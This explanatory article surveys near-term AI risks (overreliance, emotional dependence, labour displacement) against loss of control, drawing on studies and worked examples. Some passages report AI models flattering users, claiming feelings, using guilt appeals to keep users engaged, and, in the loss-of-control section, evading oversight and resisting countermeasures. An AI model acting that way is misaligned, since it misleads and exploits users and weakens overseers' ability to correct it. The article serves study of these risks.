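# Near-term AI risks: overreliance, emotional dependence and labour displacement, compared with loss of control

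## What the three risks are and how they are classified

Near-term AI risks are harms that AI systems can cause now, or will soon be able to cause, without being superintelligent, meaning better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Three of these risks affect ordinary users and workers. People can follow an AI system's advice when it is wrong (overreliance), turn to a chatbot for comfort or company and find it hard to stop (emotional dependence), or lose work because software now does it (labour displacement). Debates about AI policy often compare these harms with loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will act outside human direction and that people will not easily be able to stop them. Evidence of overreliance, dependence and displacement comes from trials, surveys, chat logs and payrolls, while the case for worrying about loss of control relies more heavily on laboratory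 tests of models and arguments about future systems.

### Overreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong when the user's own judgment, or a check, would have done better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer who pastes in a chatbot's code without noticing a security hole is overrelying on the chatbot, even if they think poorly of it and were only in a hurry. Expertise gives limited protection. In one case that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, lawyers filed a court brief with six case citations that a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) had made up.

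People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so it can't be measured only by how often people agree with the AI. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and Anna and Ben each accept 80 of its answers. Anna accepts the 80 correct answers and overrules the 20 wrong ones, so she scores 100. Ben accepts all 20 wrong answers and overrules 20 correct ones, so he scores 60, which is worse than if he had followed the AI every time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, raises this objection to studies that report only how often people agree with the AI.

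The calculation also requires knowing which answers are correct. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people now ask language models about careers, relationships and ethics, where there is no agreed benchmark and nobody can say with confidence which answers users were wrong to accept. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, makes errors even harder to notice because the wrong answer is often the one the user already believed.

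Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish a single lapse from "overdependence", the habit of handing over tasks that one could do oneself. They note that overdependence can arise without any overreliance, as when someone delegates every email to a system that never makes a mistake. Both can lead to deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never developing it, because an AI system does the task. Ibrahim and colleagues give two reasons why this could do more harm than pocket calculators did by weakening mental arithmetic. A calculator is almost always right, whereas language models still make mistakes across the areas where people use them. Arithmetic is also a narrow skill, whereas people need the abilities now at stake (critical reasoning, writing and judgment) to catch those mistakes. The first reason will weaken as models improve, but the second will not, because so much else depends on critical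 reasoning.

### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence is reliance on an AI system for comfort or company that is distressing to interrupt or that crowds out other relationships. An example would be a man who turns down invitations so he can talk to a chatbot every evening, and who is distressed when the service goes offline. Affection for a chatbot or heavy use of one does not meet the definition by itself.

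Something similar happened on a large scale in 2023, when the company Luka withdrew some features of Replika, its companion app. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind, reports that users wrote on social media that they felt they had lost their best friend, or that their partner had been lobotomised. Their distress shows that they were attached to Replika and that interrupting the attachment was painful, but not whether Replika had displaced other people in their lives.

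An AI companion is a conversational system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, defines companions more narrowly, as chatbots that developers design for emotional engagement. It notes that some companion apps have tens of millions of users. The wider definition is more useful here because, as the report also notes, people sometimes become attached to general-purpose chatbots that they first used for work. The threshold for dependence varies too. The report describes dependence in near-clinical terms that include craving, self-deception and an unhealthy pattern of submission. A study that uses this threshold will find fewer dependent users than one that asks people whether they would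 miss their chatbot.

Part of the explanation may be how the model behaves. A relationship-seeking AI behaves as if it wanted a personal bond, for instance by claiming feelings or disclosing things about itself. Gabriel and colleagues recommended that assistants should not claim to have thoughts and feelings, because users may wrongly infer that the assistant cares about them.

### Labour displacement and worker disengagement

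Labour displacement is a fall in employment because AI does the work. It includes both layoffs and hiring that never happens. For example, a small company may stop paying a freelance translator for its product pages and use a chatbot instead. The translator then loses that work without being formally dismissed.

Economists often start with AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is doing. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging economies are exposed. These figures are not forecasts of job losses, because a translator whose client replaces her with AI software is as exposed as one who uses the same software to take on twice as many clients. The first case is automating use, in which AI does a task in the worker's place, and the second is augmenting use, in which AI helps the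 worker do the task.

Worker disengagement is a fall in effort, attention or motivation among people who still have their jobs but work with AI. For example, a copy-editor who once rewrote articles might now approve machine drafts all day, reading each one a little less closely than the last. Payroll data would not reveal this, since her employment and salary have not changed. Researchers can detect the harm only by asking her or watching her work. Remedies for job loss, such as unemployment insurance and retraining, would not relieve her boredom. Disengagement may also increase overreliance, since an inattentive reviewer misses more errors.

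### Why weak systems can cause these harms

Older research shows that people can become emotionally dependent on a machine, or rely on it too much, even when it has little intelligence. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements back into questions, without understanding what the words meant. Weizenbaum recalled in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. By the 1990s psychologists studying automated cockpits and control rooms had a name, automation bias, for people's tendency to give automated output too much weight and to discount evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues describe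 two forms of it from aviation and monitoring tasks, in which operators overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag or acted on advice that was wrong. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished this "misuse" of automation from "disuse", in which people ignore a machine that would have helped them. Ibrahim and colleagues still treat the two as opposite failures.

A machine doesn't even need to speak for people to become attached to it. Gabriel and colleagues mention owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, who did some of the cleaning themselves so that the robot could rest. Labour displacement requires only that a machine do enough of a job, well enough and cheaply enough, even if it is bad at everything else.

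More capable AI systems will still change these harms, though not all in the same direction. A more accurate adviser gives users fewer wrong answers to accept, but it may lead them to stop checking. A more versatile system can take over more jobs.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. Such cases would require systems that can evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist countermeasures. They judged that the systems of 2025 were not good enough at these things to cause a severe loss of control.

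They call these scenarios active and distinguish them from passive loss of control, in which widespread adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions and other important functions. A related idea is gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Researchers also study situational disempowerment, in which an individual user comes away from an AI system with false beliefs or inauthentic value judgments, or acts against their own values. These terms describe how overreliance and displacement might lead to a loss of human control without any AI system actively undermining it.

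### Where published classifications put the harms

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest catalogue. It sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and its database has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Bengio and colleagues use three headings: malicious use, malfunctions (the system fails to operate as intended) and systemic risks (harm follows from widespread deployment across society). Gabriel and colleagues (2024) wrote about assistants that could plan and act for a user, and organised their study around the parties involved, from the user and the assistant to society at large.

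| Harm | Slattery and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Gabriel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance on advice | 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use | Systemic: human autonomy | Human–assistant interaction: undue trust |
| Emotional dependence | 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use | Systemic: human autonomy | Human–assistant interaction: emotional dependence |
| Weaker thinking skills | 5.2, loss of human agency and autonomy | Systemic: human autonomy | Human–assistant interaction: limits on personal development |
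| Labour displacement | 6.2, inequality and declining job quality | Systemic: labour market | Societal impacts: job loss |
| AI acting against human goals | 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals | Malfunction: loss of control | Value alignment and safety |

The categories overlap. Slattery and colleagues put both mass unemployment and duller remaining jobs in subdomain 6.2, so anyone who wants to separate displacement from poor work has to do it themselves. Their longer description of 5.2, in the domain of human-computer interaction, also mentions job displacement. In the scheme of Bengio and colleagues, the case of the lawyers' invented citations would fall under two headings. The fabrication is a reliability failure, which they class as a malfunction, and the lawyers' acceptance of it is automation bias, which they class as a risk to autonomy. A footnote in their chapter on loss of control refers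 readers to the chapter on autonomy for passive loss of control. A reader who treats the headings as separate problems could miss the connection.

Slattery and colleagues found overreliance in 33 per cent of the frameworks, loss of agency in 34 per cent, inequality and declining job quality in 44 per cent, and AI pursuing its own goals in 49 per cent. These figures measure how many frameworks discuss each risk. Slattery and colleagues did not rate likelihood or severity, so the figures do not rank the dangers.

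The classifications differ most in how they treat dependence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts "emotional or material dependence" and misplaced trust in a single subdomain, 5.1. Gabriel and colleagues separate them. They say emotional attachment makes it hard for users to stop using an assistant even when they want to, while material dependence (reliance on the assistant for practical tasks) means they would be worse off if they stopped. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), a summary of the DeepMind study of the same title, accordingly lists emotional dependence, material dependence and undue trust as three entries.

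One reason to classify overreliance and emotional dependence together is that attachment could be a cause of overreliance. Slattery and colleagues report the view that users who feel emotional trust in a system are more likely to follow its suggestions. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the link plausible but list it as a matter for future research. Until someone establishes it, separate entries are safer, because the harms call for different measurements and remedies. A researcher can score overreliance against correct answers, but has to study loneliness or attachment by asking what happens when the chatbot is unavailable and whom the user still sees. An uncertainty warning beside a doubtful answer may help someone who accepts advice too readily, but it offers little to someone who knows the chatbot makes mistakes and still cannot bear to be without it. For material dependence, the natural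 remedy is to make leaving easier, for example by letting users take their data to a competitor.

### How to read the studies

Researchers have studied these harms using theory, experiments, surveys, chat logs, employment records and case reports. With theory, they can work out what would follow from stated assumptions, but they need other methods to establish whether those assumptions hold.

Much of the difficulty comes from selection effects. A selection effect is a difference between users and non-users that existed before the use and that a reader can mistake for its result. Say that companion users average 50 on a loneliness scale and non-users average 40. The chatbots appear to make people lonelier. But suppose the users would have averaged 53 without them. Then the chatbots lowered loneliness by 3 points, and lonely people were simply more likely to download them. In general:

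observed difference = effect of use on the users + difference that would have existed anyway

In this invented example, −3 and 13 add up to 10, and the survey gives only that total. The concern is real, since Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier AI use.

Randomisation deals with the problem by letting chance decide who uses the system. If the groups are large enough, they will start out nearly alike in loneliness, age, temperament and all other traits, including those nobody thought to measure. A later difference between them then reflects the assignment. But a randomised four-week trial still can't show what happens over four years, and its volunteers may not be typical. It can also miss the people of most interest, because someone assigned to chat with a companion for twenty minutes a day may never form the bond that someone who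 sought out a companion would.

Researchers can use surveys to study people in their ordinary lives and ask about feelings that no database records. The results depend on who agrees to answer and on how well respondents know themselves. Surveying the same people repeatedly can establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, though a third event, such as a divorce, may have caused both.

Chat logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on users' memories. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Logs can support such a figure for behaviour inside the chat, but they don't record what happened afterwards, such as whether users took the advice, telephoned a friend or felt worse the next morning. They also don't show how users would have fared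 without the chatbot.

Employment records cover very many workers and do not rely on memory, but they rarely show who used AI. Researchers therefore compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI before and after an event such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If employment falls only in the highly exposed occupations, AI is a possible explanation, but so is anything else that affected those occupations at the same time.

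Case reports, including lawsuits and newspaper accounts, describe single events in detail. They can show that a harm is possible and suggest how it came about, often before any systematic study exists. They cannot give a rate, because that requires knowing both how many people used the system and how many it harmed, and because dramatic cases are the ones that reach a court or a newspaper. Large collections of cases have the same weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and counted an entry as overreliance only when all three agreed. The yearly number of overreliance incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, which could reflect more harm, more users or more reporters looking for such stories.

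## Theories of how each harm arises

Each of the three harms has at least one theory precise enough for data to contradict it. The theory of overreliance is the easiest to state, because it starts from counts of right and wrong answers.

### What overreliance costs

Suppose an insurance assessor has to approve or reject 100 claims, each with a correct answer. An AI system gets 80 right. Working alone, the assessor would get 60 right, including 8 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong.

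| | Assessor right | Assessor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If she always defers to the AI, she gets 80 right. If she could always tell whose answer to use, she would get 88. She therefore loses 8 correct answers through overreliance, even though she gets 20 more right by deferring than by working alone. In the remaining 12 cases, she and the AI are both wrong. Accepting the AI's answer in those cases counts as overreliance only if a check, such as a call to the garage that repaired the car, would have exposed the mistake.

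Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure human-AI teams in roughly this way in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their baseline is the score of the human or the AI working alone, whichever is higher, which is 80 in this example. Their upper limit is the score of an ideally rational person who sees the case and both recommendations. That limit is 88 only if that information reveals who is right, so the room for improvement may be smaller than 8.

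As with Anna and Ben, it matters which cases the assessor relies on the AI for, as well as how many. She and the AI disagree in 36 cases, and ideally she would follow the AI in 28 of them, or 78 per cent. If she followed it in 78 per cent of disagreements chosen at random, she would average about 76 correct answers, fewer than if she always deferred. Guo and colleagues would call this a discrimination loss, because she can't tell good advice from bad. They would call the 8 answers lost by always deferring a reliance loss. To measure either, an experimenter has to record the person's own answer before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the two answers match, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the AI.

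Choosing well is difficult because the AI is usually right when the two disagree. By overruling it, the assessor can gain at most 8 correct answers and lose as many as 28. She does better than always deferring only if she is more than 3.5 times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on people who saw a model's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, so they were only 1.7 times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one. With those rates the assessor would score about 77, which is lower than if she always deferred.

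People can sometimes do much better than this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from a law-school admission test, along with AI answers that were right 60 per cent of the time. Participants who also read the model's explanations answered 72.5 per cent correctly on average, though they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

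### Why a more accurate AI can weaken checking

One reason to defer too often is that thinking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person will accept an AI system's answer when:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort cost ÷ (reward if right + penalty if wrong)

If a right answer earns £1, a wrong one costs £1, and avoiding the effort of working it out is worth 30p, a person should accept a drop in accuracy of up to 15 percentage points to avoid that effort. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of being right will therefore accept advice that has only a 70 per cent chance. If the reward and penalty both rise to £5, the acceptable drop shrinks to 3 points and she should do the work herself. The theory predicts that people will defer less when the stakes rise or when they earn a bonus for solving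 problems independently. If large changes in the stakes made no difference, effort would be a poor explanation. Deferring may be sensible for the person who saves the effort and still do harm, since a patient or client often suffers from the mistake.

The same reasoning applies when the AI improves. Someone who checks 100 answers will find 20 errors if the AI is 80 per cent accurate and only 2 if it is 98 per cent accurate, for the same amount of work. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who chooses how hard to check. In a simple version, effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance of catching an AI error, and its cost is half of effort squared. If the worker earns a fixed amount for each correct answer, a little more effort pays off only when the AI has made a mistake, so the best choice is:

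effort = AI error rate × pay per correct answer

With pay of 2.5 per correct answer, in the same units as the effort cost, the results are:

| AI error rate | Worker's effort | Errors left after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.75 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 7.5% |
| 2% | 0.05 | 1.9% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent, the final work gets worse, because the worker's attention falls faster than the AI improves. Below 20 per cent, the AI improves enough to make up for the lost attention. The exact numbers depend on assuming that full effort catches every error, which overstates how well workers check. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua derives a similar U-shaped curve from a different model and reports an experiment in which recruiters with better AI judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with worse AI.

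Paying workers more for accuracy becomes expensive as AI errors become rarer. To keep effort at 0.5, the employer must pay 2.5 per correct answer when the AI errs 20 per cent of the time, but 25 when it errs 2 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as the error rate falls. They suggest planting known errors among the tasks and paying workers to catch them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however accurate the AI is. If workers still didn't check, boredom or misplaced trust would be a better explanation than insufficient pay.

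Older research on automation supports part of this theory. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which operators became complacent more readily when a system was highly reliable. But it also cites an experiment in which people monitoring unreliable automation caught fewer failures than people doing the task manually. Workers who responded only to incentives should have watched such a system closely, so something else must also matter.

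Overreliance may arise partly because people who stop checking AI answers also stop learning about errors. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who could solve a task alone, accept an AI answer or verify it. Users learned how good an answer was only by verifying it, and unchecked answers tended to look better than they were. Biswas then let users see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, which made doing so more attractive. With a poor AI and hard tasks, strengthening this influence reduced verification from 29 per cent of choices to 0.2 per cent.

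In the simulation, making checks easier helped only a little, whereas making colleagues' checks visible could restore verification completely. These results depend on settings that Biswas chose, so they aren't forecasts. An employer could test the idea by showing one team how often colleagues verify AI output and another how often they accept it unchecked. If both teams then checked equally often, that would be evidence against the social part of the theory.

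A related theory is that workers disengage when they expect AI to make most decisions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model in which such workers have less reason to gather useful information themselves. An organisation may then do better to leave decisions with its staff, even if the AI makes better predictions, because it would otherwise lose the information they would have gathered.

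### Wanting a chatbot more than liking it

One theory of emotional dependence comes from research on addiction. Pay and effort explain little about this harm, since nobody pays a person to talk to a companion app. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that people can come to want something more without enjoying it more. On their account, repeated drug use makes part of the brain's dopamine system more sensitive in vulnerable people. This strengthens "wanting", the pull of the drug and of anything associated with it, but not "liking", the pleasure of taking it.

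*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that how much an animal or person wants something can change without a matching change in how much they like it. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions stopped seeking food, but their faces still showed pleasure when experimenters put something sweet in their mouths. In a ten-year study of drinkers, people who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

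If the theory applies to chatbots, a lonely man might enjoy his first few conversations with an AI companion and soon feel an urge to open the app when he gets a notification or is alone in his flat in the evening. The urge would grow with repetition, but the conversations wouldn't become more enjoyable. After some months, he would use the app much more than his enjoyment of it could explain.

The theory predicts that wanting will rise while liking stays level or falls, so researchers have to measure the two separately and more than once to test it. If both fall, the user is getting bored, and if both rise, the user may have found something they like. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction for relationship-seeking AI in a four-week randomised trial.

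The analogy with drugs has limits. Robinson and Berridge designed their theory for drug addiction and extend it only to some people with behavioural addictions such as compulsive gambling. They also use "wanting" to mean something that people can't always report. In one experiment, cocaine users kept choosing a very weak dose over a placebo while insisting that both were placebos. A questionnaire about whether someone hopes to use an AI companion again measures only conscious desire, so it can't establish that chatbots affect the brain as drugs do. People are also likely to react differently. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted. If chatbots affect a much smaller minority, an average across all users could easily hide the effect.

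*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) starts instead from attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. An AI companion is always available, seems sympathetic and rarely criticises, so a distressed user can easily come to depend on it for comfort. It can also appear to need comfort itself. If an app responds to "goodnight" by complaining about being left alone, the user has to give up a source of comfort while feeling that they are abandoning someone. De Freitas predicts that the more attached users already are to the app, the longer such guilt appeals will keep them there. An experimenter could test this by strengthening attachment in one group, for instance with a more personalised companion, and checking whether guilt appeals worked better on that group.

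### Whether AI company replaces human company

The social displacement hypothesis is that attachment to a chatbot reduces contact with other people, because an hour spent with a chatbot is an hour that the user can't spend with friends. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, add that human relationships provide things that a chatbot may not, such as mutual commitment and shared experiences, so replacing them with a chatbot lowers well-being. Displacement does harm only if both parts of this argument are true. If the hour with the chatbot replaces an hour of television, for example, the user spends no less time with friends.

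The rival hypothesis is that AI supplements human company for people who have little of it. Someone who is housebound or has just moved to a new city may have nobody to talk to in the evening. A chatbot may be better than no company, and it might even help them practise conversation. De Freitas reports evidence that AI companions briefly relieve loneliness, but considers it unsettled whether they replace human company.

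Selection effects make it hard to tell from a survey whether heavy chatbot use leads people to see others less, or whether people who already see fewer others use chatbots more. Zhang and colleagues found that users of Character.AI, a popular companion app, spent less time with others in person if they were more engaged with chatbots. But the study measured both in the same follow-up survey, so the finding doesn't show which came first.

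An experiment that changed people's access to an AI companion would be more informative. If AI mainly displaces time with friends, people given access should see their friends less, then more again when the service goes offline. If AI mainly supplements scarce company, their social lives should change little and their loneliness should fall, particularly if they already had few friends. Both hypotheses may be right about different people, so a trial that reports only an average could miss harm to sociable users and benefits to isolated ones.

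### How training on approval could affect chatbots

These theories take the chatbot's behaviour as given, but developers influence it through training. In a common method, people choose which of two answers from a model they prefer, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. Kirk and colleagues point out that these comparisons typically cover brief, isolated exchanges, while people may use the resulting model for months.

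Suppose a user describes his plan to leave his job and open a café. One answer praises his courage, while the other points out that he forgot to budget for rent. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the praise, training on their choices will make the model more likely to praise the next user's plan, even if nobody at the company intends this. The trouble caused by the missing rent can't affect the training, because it would come months after the raters had finished.

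Raters may also prefer a chatbot that says it missed the user to one that says it is a computer program, even if the warmer answer encourages a dependence that the user later regrets. Training on short-term approval could therefore produce both sycophantic and relationship-seeking models.

The argument holds only if raters prefer flattery or intimacy often enough to affect training and developers leave the problem uncorrected. Neither is inevitable, because raters can mark down an answer that they know is wrong, and developers can instruct them to do so or train the model separately to disagree. Users' ratings of chats that distort their beliefs provide some evidence about whether raters have this preference. A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings collected a month later. If the copy trained on immediate ratings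 were no more flattering or intimate, the timing of approval would not be the cause.

Kirk and colleagues also used an AI model to score the behaviour of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a 1-to-10 scale. The approval theory predicts this trend, but companies could have produced it on purpose. De Freitas notes that companion apps usually make money from engagement, which gives their makers a reason to encourage attachment whatever the raters prefer.

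### How automation changes the demand for workers

For labour displacement, the standard starting point is a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, divide production into tasks. To publish a translated novel, for example, a company has to translate, edit, print and sell it. Machines or software can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the others. The model then follows the total amount that employers pay their workers:

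wage bill = value added × labour's share

Automation has two opposing effects on the wage bill. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which reduces labour's share of value added (the value of a company's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys). This is the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper, so output can grow and create more demand for people in the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. Other technologies create tasks in which people have an advantage, and these raise labour's share again. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this new-task effect reinstatement.

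A company that adds £100 million of value and pays 60 per cent of it to workers has a wage bill of £60 million. If automation reduces the workers' share to 50 per cent and raises value added to £110 million, the wage bill falls to £55 million, even though the company has become more productive. If new tasks then raise the workers' share to 55 per cent, the wage bill rises to £60.5 million. The model doesn't show how much of a change in the wage bill comes from employment and how much from wages.

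The model used by Acemoglu and Restrepo implies that mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation. Software that is only slightly cheaper than the staff it replaces still takes away their work, but it saves too little money to create much demand for other workers. They use the model to attribute slower US employment growth over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, slower creation of new tasks and weak productivity growth.

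Suppose 100 translators produce 100 manuals a month, and AI removes 40 per cent of the labour in each manual. The company then needs only 60 translators for the same output. To keep all 100 employed, it has to sell 100 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 167 manuals a month, 67 per cent more than before. In general, if AI removes a fraction *x* of the labour in each unit, output has to rise by a fraction *x* ÷ (1 − *x*) to keep employment level.

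Whether that is realistic depends on the customers. If wages were half the cost of a manual, the AI were free and the company passed on all its savings, the price would fall by 20 per cent, and customers would have to respond by ordering 67 per cent more. That could happen if many small companies had wanted translations but couldn't afford them. It is unlikely if everyone who needs a manual already has one. New tasks would make the target easier to reach. If translators also had to check the AI's technical terms, so that the labour in each manual fell by only 30 per cent, output would have to rise by 43 per cent.

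Level employment doesn't refute the model, because the effects can offset each other. A better test is its prediction that automation by itself always reduces labour's share of an industry's value added. If an industry automated many tasks without creating new ones and labour's share stayed the same or rose, the model would be wrong about that industry.

Companies can also influence which effect dominates through the kind of AI they choose. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine different AI systems for aircraft maintenance. One guides untrained people through each repair, which makes a mechanic's expertise less valuable. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose faults and learn new skills. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will more often be useful as an adviser to trained workers, because an adviser doesn't have to be nearly flawless,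 as an automatic system does. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable, and it assumes that users will notice the adviser's mistakes.

### Why entry-level work might go first

We can't tell from the task model which workers will lose out first, but beginners are at particular risk if their tasks are easier for AI to do. A trainee lawyer may spend most of the day summarising documents, a task that a colleague can specify clearly and check quickly, while a partner decides whether to settle a case and reassures an anxious client. Suppose AI can do 70 per cent of the trainees' work and 20 per cent of the partners'. A firm with ten of each would then need three trainees and eight partners to produce the same output.

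Hiring practices could increase the difference in how labour displacement affects junior and senior workers. An employer who needs fewer people can avoid redundancy payments and arguments by leaving vacancies unfilled, which hurts people looking for their first job. Senior staff also know things about clients and past mistakes that nobody has written down, so the firm has more to lose by letting them go.

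But AI could also favour beginners. If it supplies the experience they lack, as the imagined guide for untrained aircraft technicians does, an employer might replace senior staff with cheaper juniors. Payroll records can help researchers decide between these possibilities, because they allow comparisons between age groups within the same occupation. If AI displaces entry-level work first, employment should fall among young workers in jobs with high AI exposure but not among their older colleagues. An equal fall among young people in jobs with little exposure would suggest another cause, such as a general slowdown in hiring.

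A firm that hires fewer trainees saves their salaries immediately but may have trouble finding experienced staff years later. Any shortage also affects competitors who would have hired those trainees once they had learned the job.

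## Experiments on trust in AI advice

In an experiment on overreliance, researchers can use questions with known answers, control how often the AI is wrong and randomly choose who may consult it.

### Questions chosen so that the AI would fail

In *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. The researchers had picked details seldom mentioned online, so the model was unlikely to have learned them from its training text.

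In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those with AI declined 6 per cent. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers recorded in advance. This time the rates were 44 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with it. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

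| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
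| 4: AI answer shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 3, people with no AI and no money at stake gave wrong answers to 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 87 per cent when they had AI. Of that 47-point increase, 30 points came from questions people would otherwise have left unanswered and 17 from questions they would otherwise have got right.

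People also became much more confident. In experiment 2, which asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 with no money at stake and from 37.7 to 73.5 with money at stake. Asking for ratings may itself have encouraged guessing, since fewer people in this experiment said they didn't know, even without AI.

Putting money at stake helped a little, but most of the deference to the AI remained. In experiment 3, the incentive reduced the number of times people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and it raised the share of correct answers among people with AI in every experiment that tested it. In experiment 4, people with AI and money at stake got 14 per cent of the questions right and 79 per cent wrong, which works out at a loss of about 39 cents each over the six questions. People without AI lost about 4 cents, and anyone who left all six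 blank would have lost nothing. These amounts were small in absolute terms but not relative to the basic payment of 30p.

Most participants probably believed what they read, as their confidence ratings suggest. Laziness alone is a hard way to explain these results. The effort theory correctly predicts that people will defer less when mistakes have worse consequences, but anyone who doubted the AI and didn't want to think could have typed "I don't know". That took no more effort than copying the AI's answer and carried no penalty.

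Marcoccia and colleagues used questions that the AI would get wrong because following good advice looks the same whether or not a person has thought about it. When the advice is wrong, people who defer to it become less accurate. Because the questions were chosen this way, we can't use the experiments to estimate how often real advice is wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the film questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one. The experiments also don't show whether the drop in "I don't know" answers would be as large if the AI were usually right.

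### When deferring is reasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues' results show the harm of deferring to a bad adviser, but they don't show that the participants who deferred were irrational. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that these participants can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. If someone expects to get about a quarter of the questions right, and their chatbot has usually been right about films, it is reasonable for them to accept its answer. Nothing during the experiment would have corrected their belief that the chatbot was reliable, because participants never learned which answers were wrong.

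Refusing good advice can be just as harmful. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which those who could use a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those who couldn't. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of the students with AI found the diagnosis and none of those without it did.

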